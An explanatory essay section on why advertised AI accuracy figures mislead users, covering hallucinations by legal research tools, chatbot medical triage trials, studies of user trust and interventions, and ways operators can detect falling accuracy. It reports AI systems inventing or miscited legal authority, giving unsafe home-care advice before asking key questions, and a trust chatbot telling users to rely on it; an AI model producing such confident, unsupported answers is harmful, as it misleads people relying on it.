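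Distrusting an alert system may therefore do little to protect clinicians from a wrong diagnosis on the same screen, and may not even protect them from the alert system's own missed cases. In the 2021 evaluation, 44 of every 1,000 hospitalizations involved sepsis without an alert, and a nurse who has learned to doubt alerts could still be somewhat reassured when none appears.

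## Language model products: legal research and medical questions

Unlike a sepsis model, which does one job with one kind of record, a language model answers questions about almost anything. Yet its maker often describes it with a single percentage too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) notes that OpenAI frequently highlights accuracy when it announces a model, and that Google did so for Gemini 2.5. These figures usually come from benchmarks, so a benchmark score is the stated accuracy for someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot.

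### One score for many kinds of question

A benchmark score depends on the mix of questions the test makers picked, just as the 89% in the office example depended on the test's share of easy cases. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that people who use a language model choose the questions themselves. Their mix can also change with the model, because people give a model the tasks they think it can do. Vafa and colleagues treat this as a kind of distribution shift. Everyone who used the model in the office met the same mix, but each chatbot user creates their own, so the same model can be right 95% of the time for one person and 60% for another.

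Users also ask questions in their own way, which can greatly affect the answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, directed 51.6% of emergencies to less urgent care than they needed. Their prompts required the model to answer with one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave five other models a severe asthma case. Three of them recommended the emergency department in only 0% to 24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, but in every trial when they could answer in their own words.

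The average effect was much smaller, and it did not always favor free answers. On Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 basic cases, six models scored 81.8% with the original prompts and 78.7% when the same facts came in a patient's words and the models could answer freely. On the four cases that were clearly emergencies, the error rate rose from 17% to 50%, although each of those errors was advice to get care the same day, one category below "emergency department now". A published failure rate can thus depend on test format as much as a published success rate does. The 51.6% figure also came from only four cases, each in 16 versions.

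### Legal tools advertised as free of hallucinations

Lawyers have particular reason to fear hallucinations (invented content), since courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT made up. Sellers of legal research software responded with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database, then gives the question and the documents it finds to a language model.

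LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said that its assistant "does not make up facts", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that none of the companies had published evidence for these claims. Sellers in the US must have such evidence before they advertise.

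Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, to show that they had not chosen questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general legal questions, some from the bar exam. Another 70 concerned a particular court's rules or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which had no database to search.

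The researchers scored each answer by hand, first for whether it was correct and then, if it was, for whether the sources it cited supported it. A single false statement made an answer incorrect. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it. For example, an answer saying that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage and citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would count as hallucinated even though the statement was true at the time. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A fourth reviewer, who had not seen the first scores, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

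| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | About 18% | About 47% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. For Ask Practical Law AI, this was largely because it left questions unanswered or gave answers without support, since it could search only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. When it did give a full answer, the answer was wrong or badly sourced nearly half the time.

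Westlaw's high rate comes partly from the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. More words mean more chances to make a mistake. If both tools had made errors at the same rate per word, a rate of 17% for Lexis+ AI would correspond to

1 − 0.83^(350/219) = 26%

for Westlaw. By this rough estimate, length explains a bit over half of the gap between them. It doesn't excuse the errors, because a lawyer has to check the whole answer, but it does suggest that the two tools differed less in reliability than the table implies.

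Many of the errors were hard to spot. The Westlaw tool cited a Supreme Court decision for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans when the Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as still in force, and cited the decision that had struck it down. The cited cases are real and the links work, so a lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have found nothing wrong.

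### How the sellers defended the claim

LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the tests and said that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". On this reading, the company had promised only that each link would lead to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet that standard. Their objection is sound, because lawyers cite a case to support a point, and most would take "hallucination-free citations" to mean citations that support the point. As with Epic's definition of sepsis, the seller's claim could be accurate under its own definition and still mislead a buyer who assumed a different one. Even the narrow claim may have been false, since another writer reported that in 2024 Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025.

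Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to its main research tool three times, so the first version of their study tested only the company's Ask Practical Law AI, a poor substitute because it can't search court decisions. Thomson Reuters granted access after those results came out, and the main tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Sellers could also object that the questions were harder than a lawyer's usual work. Magesh and colleagues accept that their percentages don't estimate how often the tools fail in practice, because only the companies know what lawyers ask them. Hard questions were a fair way to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, which was the purpose of the study. But a lawyer who replaced "hallucination-free" with "wrong 17% of the time" would make a milder version of the same mistake by applying a figure from one set of questions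 to another.

### Legal research since 2024

More recent test results are more favorable to AI tools. *VLAIR* (2025), by the evaluation company Vals AI, compared three legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without generative AI on 200 questions about US law. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four AI products scored within four points of one another, and the lawyers scored lower. Alexi, which makes one of the products, now advertises 80% accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers.

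This is a much more useful claim than "hallucination-free" because it comes from an outside test and gives a human score for comparison, although a gap of nine points on 200 questions is only about twice its standard error. The claim also means that one answer in five had something wrong. Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw appears in the published results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major seller took part and then kept its results private. If sellers can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to be the good ones.

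Sellers have also begun to promise surveys of state law. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's offer of "comprehensive reports" comparing the laws of all 50 states, and LexisNexis' statement that its version does weeks of research in minutes. Such a survey might leave out a state. Magesh and colleagues counted a partial answer as correct if everything in it was true, so a low hallucination rate on their test would not show that a survey was complete.

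*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated case citations didn't consistently fall. GPT-5.1, since superseded, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Buyers therefore can't assume that a newer model with higher benchmark scores will cite cases more reliably.

None of these tests measured how far lawyers trust the tools, but court records show that some people file AI output without checking it. One public list, also cited in *Commit or Abstain?*, contains 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026, a federal court considered filings by someone who admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The list can't be used to estimate what share of users do this, because nobody knows how many filings involve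 AI. It also includes people without a lawyer, and most of the earlier cases involved general chatbots rather than legal products.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis AI tools write text that "sounds reasonable" but often cite cases that don't support it. The lawyer found this out by reading the cases, which takes up some of the time the tools are meant to save.

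People without legal training are less able to check answers, and they may also ask questions differently, using everyday words for legal concepts or relying on a popular misconception. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that this could make hallucinations more frequent, and that a model may reason from the mistaken premise. That is plausible, but Magesh and colleagues offer some evidence against it. The tools did best on questions with false premises, which they often corrected. However, those questions came from researchers who knew the law, and may have been much clearer than a tenant's account of a dispute with a landlord.

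### What happened when the public asked about symptoms

In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues at Oxford measured how much it matters who puts medical questions to a language model. The trial had 1,298 participants in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a young man gets a severe headache after a night out. Each participant had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as whether to see a family doctor or go to a hospital. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, depending on their group. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine.

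The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* give these results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | About 56% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | About 44% |
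| People using other methods | Over 40% | No worse than people using the models |

People using a chatbot were significantly worse at naming the condition than people using a search engine, and no better at choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient. Even when tested alone, the models were not very good at choosing what to do. Their 94.9% score was for naming the condition, which is the easier task.

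The 94.9% figure was a sound measure of how often the models identified the condition when given the whole scenario. But a doctor had written that scenario and chosen which facts to include. Participants had the same facts in front of them and still left some out when they described the case to the chatbot. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, describes someone who reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. User mistakes, such as leaving out important symptoms, accounted for about half of the failures.

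The wording of the question also affected the advice. Two people described symptoms of the same brain bleed to GPT-4o. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and received advice to get emergency care. The other called it a terrible headache and received advice to rest in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue for doctors too, so the model's response wasn't arbitrary, but a doctor would have asked the second person how the headache began.

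More was lost after the model had answered. Replies often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people struggled to tell them apart. Some ignored a correct diagnosis. Losses at two stages multiply, so neither has to be very large. If people described their symptoms well enough to get the right suggestion 70% of the time, and accepted it half of those times, they would end up at 35%. (These two rates are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

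This makes it hard to say whether the participants trusted the models too much or too little. Some accepted a bad answer, "indigestion", while others passed over a correct diagnosis. Bean and colleagues did not vary a stated accuracy, so their trial doesn't show how reading "94.9%" would have affected participants. It might have helped those who passed over a correct diagnosis but harmed those who accepted "indigestion".

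Two objections limit what we can conclude about patients today. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told the *New York Times* that people may ask about their own health differently than they ask about an invented case. Someone in pain doesn't need to read a case description to know where it hurts. OpenAI said that its current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which Bean and colleagues tested, and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

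People with medical training can get much more from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who could use a model diagnosed correctly 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who couldn't. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The students probably knew which findings to enter and could judge whether a suggestion fitted the case. But the two trials used different diseases and materials, so training may not explain the whole difference.

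### Do newer models ask first?

Hua and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote four cases that each opened with a short, harmless-sounding message. In one, a person was throwing up and thought it was food poisoning. Later messages showed that the person had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be fatal.

Each model handled each case once, giving 12 first replies. Nine of them gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Eight asked at least three useful questions, often in the same message as the advice. The patient in the vomiting case used insulin, but none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication at the start, so a patient who closed the chat after reading the advice about bland food would never have mentioned it.

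When the researchers added a general instruction to ask the most important questions first, all 12 first replies began with questions and none gave home-care advice. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. So the instruction easily changed the order of the replies, but the models still didn't reliably ask about the decisive fact. With only four cases, all chosen to show the problem, we can't estimate how common it is. The models did better when the danger was plain. Even without the instruction, they corrected a patient's unsafe plan, such as going to sleep, eight times out of nine.

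### Guessing what a model can do

People with a benchmark score still have to guess whether a model can handle their own question. Most go by the answers they have already seen. Vafa and colleagues studied this with an online survey. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to get one question right, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, medicine and logic puzzles.

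For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise, since an answer about a television comedy is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. When they did, they followed a pattern that a small language model could learn to predict. The predictions suggest that people react more to failure. The chance of revising was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

These inferences would work well for a human expert, because someone who can solve hard problems in a subject can usually solve easy ones. Language models are less consistent. Llama 2, an older model, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one question but lost track in a nearly identical one.

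A stronger model can therefore do more harm than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model gets everything right that the first one does, and more. Suppose a user has 100 arithmetic questions and 50 of each kind of calculus. They see that the first model can't do calculus, so they give it only the arithmetic. The second impresses them, so they give it everything. If each right answer is worth $1, the results depend on what a mistake costs:

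| | Questions given to the model | Right | Wrong | Value if a mistake costs $0.50 | Value if a mistake costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 100 | 100 | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| Stronger model | 200 | 150 | 50 | $125 | −$350 |

The stronger model is the better choice when mistakes do little harm, but the weaker one is better when a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. This is because the weaker model's limits were easier to see.

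To find out whether real models behave like this, Vafa and colleagues compared the performance of eight models with what their survey predicted people would expect. They scored each model on how well people would foresee its successes and failures. When successes and failures counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When failures counted 99 times as much as successes, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the weak model Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

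The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is tiny and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. More importantly, the researchers scaled each model's score by its own number of right and wrong answers. Because the score puts so much weight on failures, it mostly measures how much people would doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, and hardly depends on how many it gets wrong. The figures imply that people would give all eight models a roughly 60% chance of being right on those questions. If GPT-4 fails on 20% of questions and a weaker model on 60%, and people doubt both equally on the questions they fail, GPT-4's users will still meet far fewer unexpected mistakes.

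So the survey shows that people in high-stakes work would be about as unprepared for GPT-4's mistakes as for those of Alpaca, a much weaker model. It doesn't show that they would have been better off with Alpaca. As the calculus example shows, being unprepared becomes dangerous when a model's successes lead people to hand over many more tasks than before. The survey didn't measure how many tasks people hand over. For each judgment, people had only one earlier answer to go on, and they never learned the model's name. Regular users see thousands of answers and may learn a model's weak spots, at least until the next version replaces it.

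### Advice from a model chosen for being wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what people do when a question falls into one of those weak spots. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little text online mentions such details, so a model trained mostly on text tends to make them up. The researchers picked Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got almost all six questions wrong. Some participants could consult it and others had no help, but everyone could say that they didn't know.

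Without a bonus for accuracy, people working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with access to the model answered 9.2% correctly. Only the third experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without a bonus, confidence averaged 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with the model.

Part of the change is that people with the model said "I don't know" less often. In the third experiment, the share of these responses fell from 17% to 1%. The largest fall, from 44% to 3%, came in a different experiment, but The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports it beside the confidence figures as if they came from the same experiment. Extra guesses can't lower the number of right answers, so using the model must also have led people to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone. In the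 third experiment, people working alone were right on about 34% of the questions they tried to answer, compared with about 10% for people with the model.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With this incentive, people asked the model less often and did better, but still worse than people without the model. In the third experiment, the average loss over six questions works out to about 8 cents for people without the model and 38 cents for people with it. Someone who said "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing. The results were much the same when the model's answer appeared automatically, as in many search engines.

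The experiments gave participants bad advice but no stated accuracy, such as 90%, and participants did not learn during the task that the model was failing. They may have expected good answers because chatbots had answered their other questions well. If so, they made the kind of inference Vafa and colleagues describe, from familiar questions to an unusual kind on which the model had little information. The researchers didn't ask about this, so it remains a guess. People may also have accepted the answers because they sounded sure, or because typing them in took less effort than thinking.

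The fall to 9% also doesn't measure how chatbots affect people's accuracy in general. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often got the others right. If people had used one of these models and accepted its answers just as readily, they would probably have scored higher on most of the questions and been just as confident about the vehicle.

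## What helps users when accuracy drops

When a model becomes less accurate, its users can follow it less often on all cases or stop following it only on the cases where it now fails. In the office example, someone who stops following the model altogether raises their accuracy from 74% to 80%, while someone who still follows it on easy cases reaches 84.5%. Users often don't notice a drop, so researchers have tried telling them about a model's limits, training them and flagging individual cases. Some of these measures help people choose when to follow the model. Others only make them less willing to follow it, which helps if the model has become less accurate than they are but hurts otherwise.

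### Telling users about a model's limits

In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each model, a short document listing the model's intended uses, test conditions and results for different groups. The practice of reporting test conditions alongside accuracy figures comes largely from this proposal, and the EU's AI Act makes part of it a legal duty. Model cards vary widely in how informative they are, and few experiments have tested what ordinary users do with the information.

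In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI system that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin lesions. Each person assessed 15 predictions, each shown with a melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score, which measured how closely the picture resembled the model's training data. Before they started, one group saw no example predictions, while three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

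Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The fifth group's ratings differed from those of the group that saw no examples. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and measures of the model's performance, such as its accuracy on the 15 cases. What people had learned beforehand explained only about 3% of the variation in this distance, and for trust the effect was significant with three of the six performance measures. The fifth group did not clearly differ from people who had seen both kinds of example without the distortions, so the warning itself may have added little. On a questionnaire about the whole system, the differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI.

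Working through 15 cases did not visibly improve calibration either. Participants never learned which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The set of cases a person received explained about a third of the variation in calibration, which Ventura and colleagues take as a sign that people noticed differences in quality. Much of this effect could appear even if people noticed no difference. Someone who rates every prediction 70 is perfectly calibrated if the model gets 70% of their cases right, but 20 points off if it gets 50% right. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Participants also never had to make a diagnosis, so the study can't show whether disclosure made them more selective in following the model.

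*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) measured choices instead of ratings. In each of 30 rounds, participants judged a loan application, a hotel review or a picture of a skin lesion. They could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The accuracy score was about 90% for all the good systems and for a third of the bad ones, which had done well on a test but failed in use. The other bad systems scored about 65%. A second score, for data quality, represented how well a system would generalize, and it was high only for good systems.

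The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and whether people saw the accuracy score or no score, with 50 people in each of the six groups. Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and saw both scores. The design implies these chances that a delegated decision would be right:

| Bad systems out of ten | Picking any system at random | Picking one with a high accuracy score | Picking one with both scores high |
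|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

The accuracy score did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them avoid bad systems. People who saw it got about 1.2 more right answers per ten tasks when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. In that case, even a system with a high accuracy score was right only a third of the time. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, so the sensible choice was to stop delegating. Yet people still delegated about a third of their tasks, with or without the score, although they learned after every round whether the answer had been right.

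Adding the data quality score greatly improved people's choices. People who saw both scores rarely picked a bad system and got about three more answers right per ten tasks than people who saw neither. They were more selective about systems but also, rightly, more willing to use one, delegating 58% of their tasks. They did the other 42% themselves and got about five fewer answers right out of 30 as a result. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI.

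The second score was always right in this experiment. A real seller can't produce such a score without knowing the buyer's data, and could exaggerate it as easily as an accuracy figure. A seller can use a model card to state where the test data came from, but the buyer has to work out how similar their own cases are. The experiment also tested both scores together only in a market where nine out of ten systems were bad, so the benefit would probably be smaller in a better market.

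Just telling people that an AI is limited helps much less. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people identify enemies and civilians in a simulated drone mission, then hear a robot's opinion. Participants knew that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong. Its advice was random, but when it disagreed with them, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. Every group received the warning, so it may have had some effect, but clearly not enough. It also gave people no way to tell which advice to reject.

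### Lessons and practice with errors

In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (2022), Chiang and Yin gave some people a short tutorial before they did a task with a model's help. The tutorials differed in whether they were interactive and whether they covered machine learning in general or the particular model. Interactive tutorials about the particular model led people who were good at the task on their own to rely less on the model for cases unlike its training data. No tutorial affected how much weaker performers relied on the model.

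This is evidence of selectivity, because over-reliance decreased on the unfamiliar cases, where the model was less accurate. It also makes sense that only the better performers changed, since they had good answers of their own to use instead. Someone who finds a case baffling may reasonably keep following a model even after learning to doubt it.

Studies of other lessons have found effects on knowledge but did not test reliance. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes work by Cao and colleagues in which five three-minute videos about AI, with examples of good and bad uses of ChatGPT, increased people's knowledge and their confidence in their own abilities. That added confidence could make people more willing to overrule the AI's answers, whether good or bad.

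Practice in finding a system's mistakes might seem a better preparation than a lesson. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested this with 234 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Everyone judged two batches of ten reviews with an AI that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words behind its predictions. Between the batches, 177 of them did a "debugging" exercise with eight more reviews. They decided whether the AI's advice was correct, adjusted misleading highlights and then learned what they had missed. The other 57 judged the eight reviews as usual. These are the averages for the people who did the exercise:

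| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Switch fraction | 34% | 28% |
| Took the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Both of the last two rows fell. People rejected more good advice and became no better at resisting bad advice, so the exercise made them less willing to follow the AI without making them more selective. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, this lowered their scores. The switch fraction fell furthest, from 39% to 29%, among people who saw the AI's wrong advice at the start of the exercise.

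The evidence for the change is modest. Of these four before-and-after changes, the researchers report only the fall in accuracy as significant across all 177 people, and fatigue could explain some of it, since sessions lasted 51 minutes on average. The exercise was also clearly a poor guide to the AI's accuracy, because half of its eight examples contained wrong advice. He and colleagues chose this mix to encourage a critical attitude and avoid revealing the true accuracy, but anyone who kept count would have seen the AI be right only 50% of the time. Participants already underestimated it before the exercise, guessing on average that it had been right on 5.8 of the first ten reviews when it had been right on eight.

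The same exercise might help people whose model's accuracy really had fallen to 50%. Training that makes people more skeptical in general therefore has to coincide with a real drop in accuracy, so someone must first detect the drop.

### Warnings about individual cases

A warning can instead appear only on outliers, cases unlike the training data. *Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues) studied people who could adjust an AI's numerical predictions. People should make larger adjustments for outliers than for ordinary cases. Suppose the AI's prediction needs raising by 2 on ordinary cases and by 10 on outliers. Someone who raises every prediction by 6 makes the right adjustment on average if the two are equally common, but is off by 4 every time.

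Participants who saw a mixture of outliers and ordinary cases made predictions that were 143% to 176% further from the ideal than those of participants who saw only one kind. Apparently, participants could find a suitable adjustment for a uniform set of cases but did not vary it enough from case to case.

In a second experiment, a warning on outliers reduced the distance from the ideal by 35% on average, and an endorsement on ordinary cases by 28%. Using both reduced it by 49%, which would cut a typical miss of 4 in the invented example to about 2. In a third experiment, the messages still helped when some cases lay only slightly outside the range of the training data.

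Of the measures tested on users here, these messages have the clearest evidence of making people more selective, because people's adjustments differed more between the two kinds of case. By contrast, the blanket warning in Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs also led people to reject more of the AI's good advice.

Outlier warnings work only if the software can detect unfamiliar cases. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on pretrial release, a simple check of each defendant's age would have flagged everyone under 25, since the model was trained only on older people. But checking each value separately would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. It would also miss any concept shift, because the cases would still look familiar. After a large shift, most cases may carry a warning, so people might start to ignore the warnings.

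### Finding out that accuracy has fallen

The people running a system can do more than its users to detect a drop. The most direct method is a spot check. They draw a random sample of recent cases, find out the right answers and count how many the model got right. Suppose the operator in the office checks 200 cases and the model was right on 148 of them. Its measured accuracy is 148 / 200 = 74%, and the 95% margin of error is

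1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200) = 0.061, or about 6 percentage points

The true accuracy is therefore probably between 68% and 80%. The stated accuracy of 89% no longer holds for these cases. If it did, fewer than one in 100 million random samples of 200 would contain 148 or fewer right answers.

Fifty cases with the same result would have a margin of 12 points, which would probably still rule out the advertised 89%. The larger sample matters for deciding whether people should stop using the model. A person working alone is right 80% of the time, and even with 200 cases, that figure is at the edge of the range for the model's accuracy.

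The sample is even more useful when the operator divides it by type of case. With the office's mix, it would contain about 60 easy cases and 140 hard ones:

| Cases | Checked | Right | Accuracy | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 57 | 95% | 80% |
| Hard | 140 | 91 | 65% | 80% |
| All | 200 | 148 | 74% | 80% |

The margin for hard cases is about 8 points, so the model is clearly worse than the person on those cases, and it is clearly better on easy ones. Telling users this gives them a reason to follow the model on easy cases but not on hard ones. If the operator reported only the corrected overall accuracy of 74%, it would only give users a reason to stop following the model.

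The cases an operator checks have to be a random sample of all those the model handles. If a school checks only the essays that a text detector flagged, it learns how many flags were right, but nothing about the AI-written essays that the detector missed. Finding the right answers can take an expert's time or months of waiting, and the cases may change again in the meantime. An operator who checks 200 cases every week and reacts to any score significantly below the old one should expect about one false alarm a year.

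Testing whether inputs have changed takes less work than checking accuracy, because it doesn't require right answers. The operator compares new inputs with the old test data and looks for differences too large to be due to chance. Suppose hard cases are recognizable and their share rises from 20% to 30%. A batch of 200 will then contain about 60 of them instead of 40. If the share were still 20%, chance would produce such a batch less than once in a thousand batches. The model's accuracy would have fallen only from 89% to 86%, a drop that a spot check of 200 cases would usually miss.

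An input test can give an early warning, but it can't measure how much accuracy has dropped. Inputs may change in ways that leave accuracy unaffected or even improve it. A test that compares 40 separate features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will raise two false alarms on average when nothing has changed. Watching the model's outputs has the same limitation. For example, when sepsis alerts jumped early in the pandemic, hospitals could see that something had changed, but not whether the additional alerts were right.

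### Estimating accuracy without right answers

Operators can't turn those unlabeled cases into a reliable accuracy figure when the data come from an unknown distribution, as He et al. remark. Suppose two offices send the model the same 200 inputs and get the same 200 answers with the same confidence scores. In one office the old rules still apply, and 148 of the answers are right. In the other, a new regulation has changed the correct answer in many cases, and only 110 are right. Because the unlabeled data are identical, any estimation method must give both offices the same figure, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

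To estimate accuracy without labels from the office, the operator has to assume something about the shift. Under covariate shift, the model's success rate on each type of case stays the same as long as the types are narrow enough. The operator can then count the cases of each type in the new data and reweight the old results to match, as in the calculation that first gave 74% for the office. But if the model's accuracy on hard cases had also fallen, to 45%, the true figure would be 60% and the estimate would still be 74%. Reweighting also can't cover types of case that never appeared in the test data, because the operator has no old results for them.

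A different method assumes label shift, in which only the frequency of each right answer changes. Take the text detector that Workado sold, with the rates estimated earlier for non-academic text. It flags 53.2% of AI-written texts and 4.2% of human ones. If a share p of the texts is AI-written, then

share flagged = 0.532p + 0.042(1 − p)

If the detector flags 14% of texts, an operator can solve this for p and get 20%. The estimated accuracy is then 0.20 × 53.2% + 0.80 × 95.8% = 87%.

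Suppose a new language model comes out and the detector catches only 26.6% of AI-written texts, half the previous rate. If a fifth of the texts are still AI-written, the share flagged falls to 8.7%. The operator, still using the old rates, concludes that only 9% of texts are AI-written and that accuracy has risen to 92%, when it has actually fallen to 82%. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the detector's rates haven't changed, and the operator can't tell from the unlabeled data that they have.

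Averaging the model's confidence scores is an even simpler way to estimate accuracy. The estimate is right only if the scores remain calibrated on the new data, and they are often too high after a shift.

These methods are still useful for deciding which texts to label. If the share of flagged texts drops sharply, an operator can use the next 200 labels on recent texts to learn whether people are using AI less or the detector is missing more AI-written text.

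### Tracking trust and accuracy together

Knowing that accuracy has fallen doesn't tell an operator whether users have adjusted. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a chatbot that tries to follow both at once. It keeps one score for the machine's trustworthiness, M, and another for the user's trust, H, both from 0 to 1. After each exchange, it calculates the gap:

gap = H − M

A large positive gap counts as over-trust, and the user sees a message to check the output carefully. A large negative gap counts as under-trust, and the user sees a message that they can rely on the system. The researchers can also have the language model correct or explain its answer.

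The trial involved 15 people, five each for tasks in hiring, finance and law, and recorded 144 steps. The user's score depended mainly on whether they accepted each answer and less on their ratings, so it combines reliance with trust. For the machine's score, a hidden observer marked the good and bad events in each session, including flaws the researchers had planted, and judged how serious each event was. The software did not measure the chatbot's accuracy.

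The system was meant to protect people from misplaced trust, but it used a benchmark score as its accuracy on a different task. The machine's score started at 0.925 in every session because the underlying language model had scored 92.5% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Users' scores started between 0.54 and 0.75, so the system classed all 15 people as trusting it too little before it had answered any questions. Its standard message to people in that state was that they could rely on it.

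In one session of the legal scenario, the machine's score fell from 0.925 to 0.730 after the first planted flaw, but the user's stayed at 0.658. The user's score then rose to 0.876. After a second flaw, the machine's score fell to 0.492, which left a gap of 0.384. The user's score didn't fall until the next step, when it dropped to 0.650. Part of this delay came from the design, because the observer marked a flaw before the user had seen the answer.

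Across all sessions, the user's score didn't change after 16 of the 25 drops in the machine's score, even though the screen displayed both scores. The standard message had little effect. When it appeared alone during over-trust, the user's score stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust by raising the machine's score, and the user's score also rose in three of them, so a smaller gap didn't mean that the user had become more careful.

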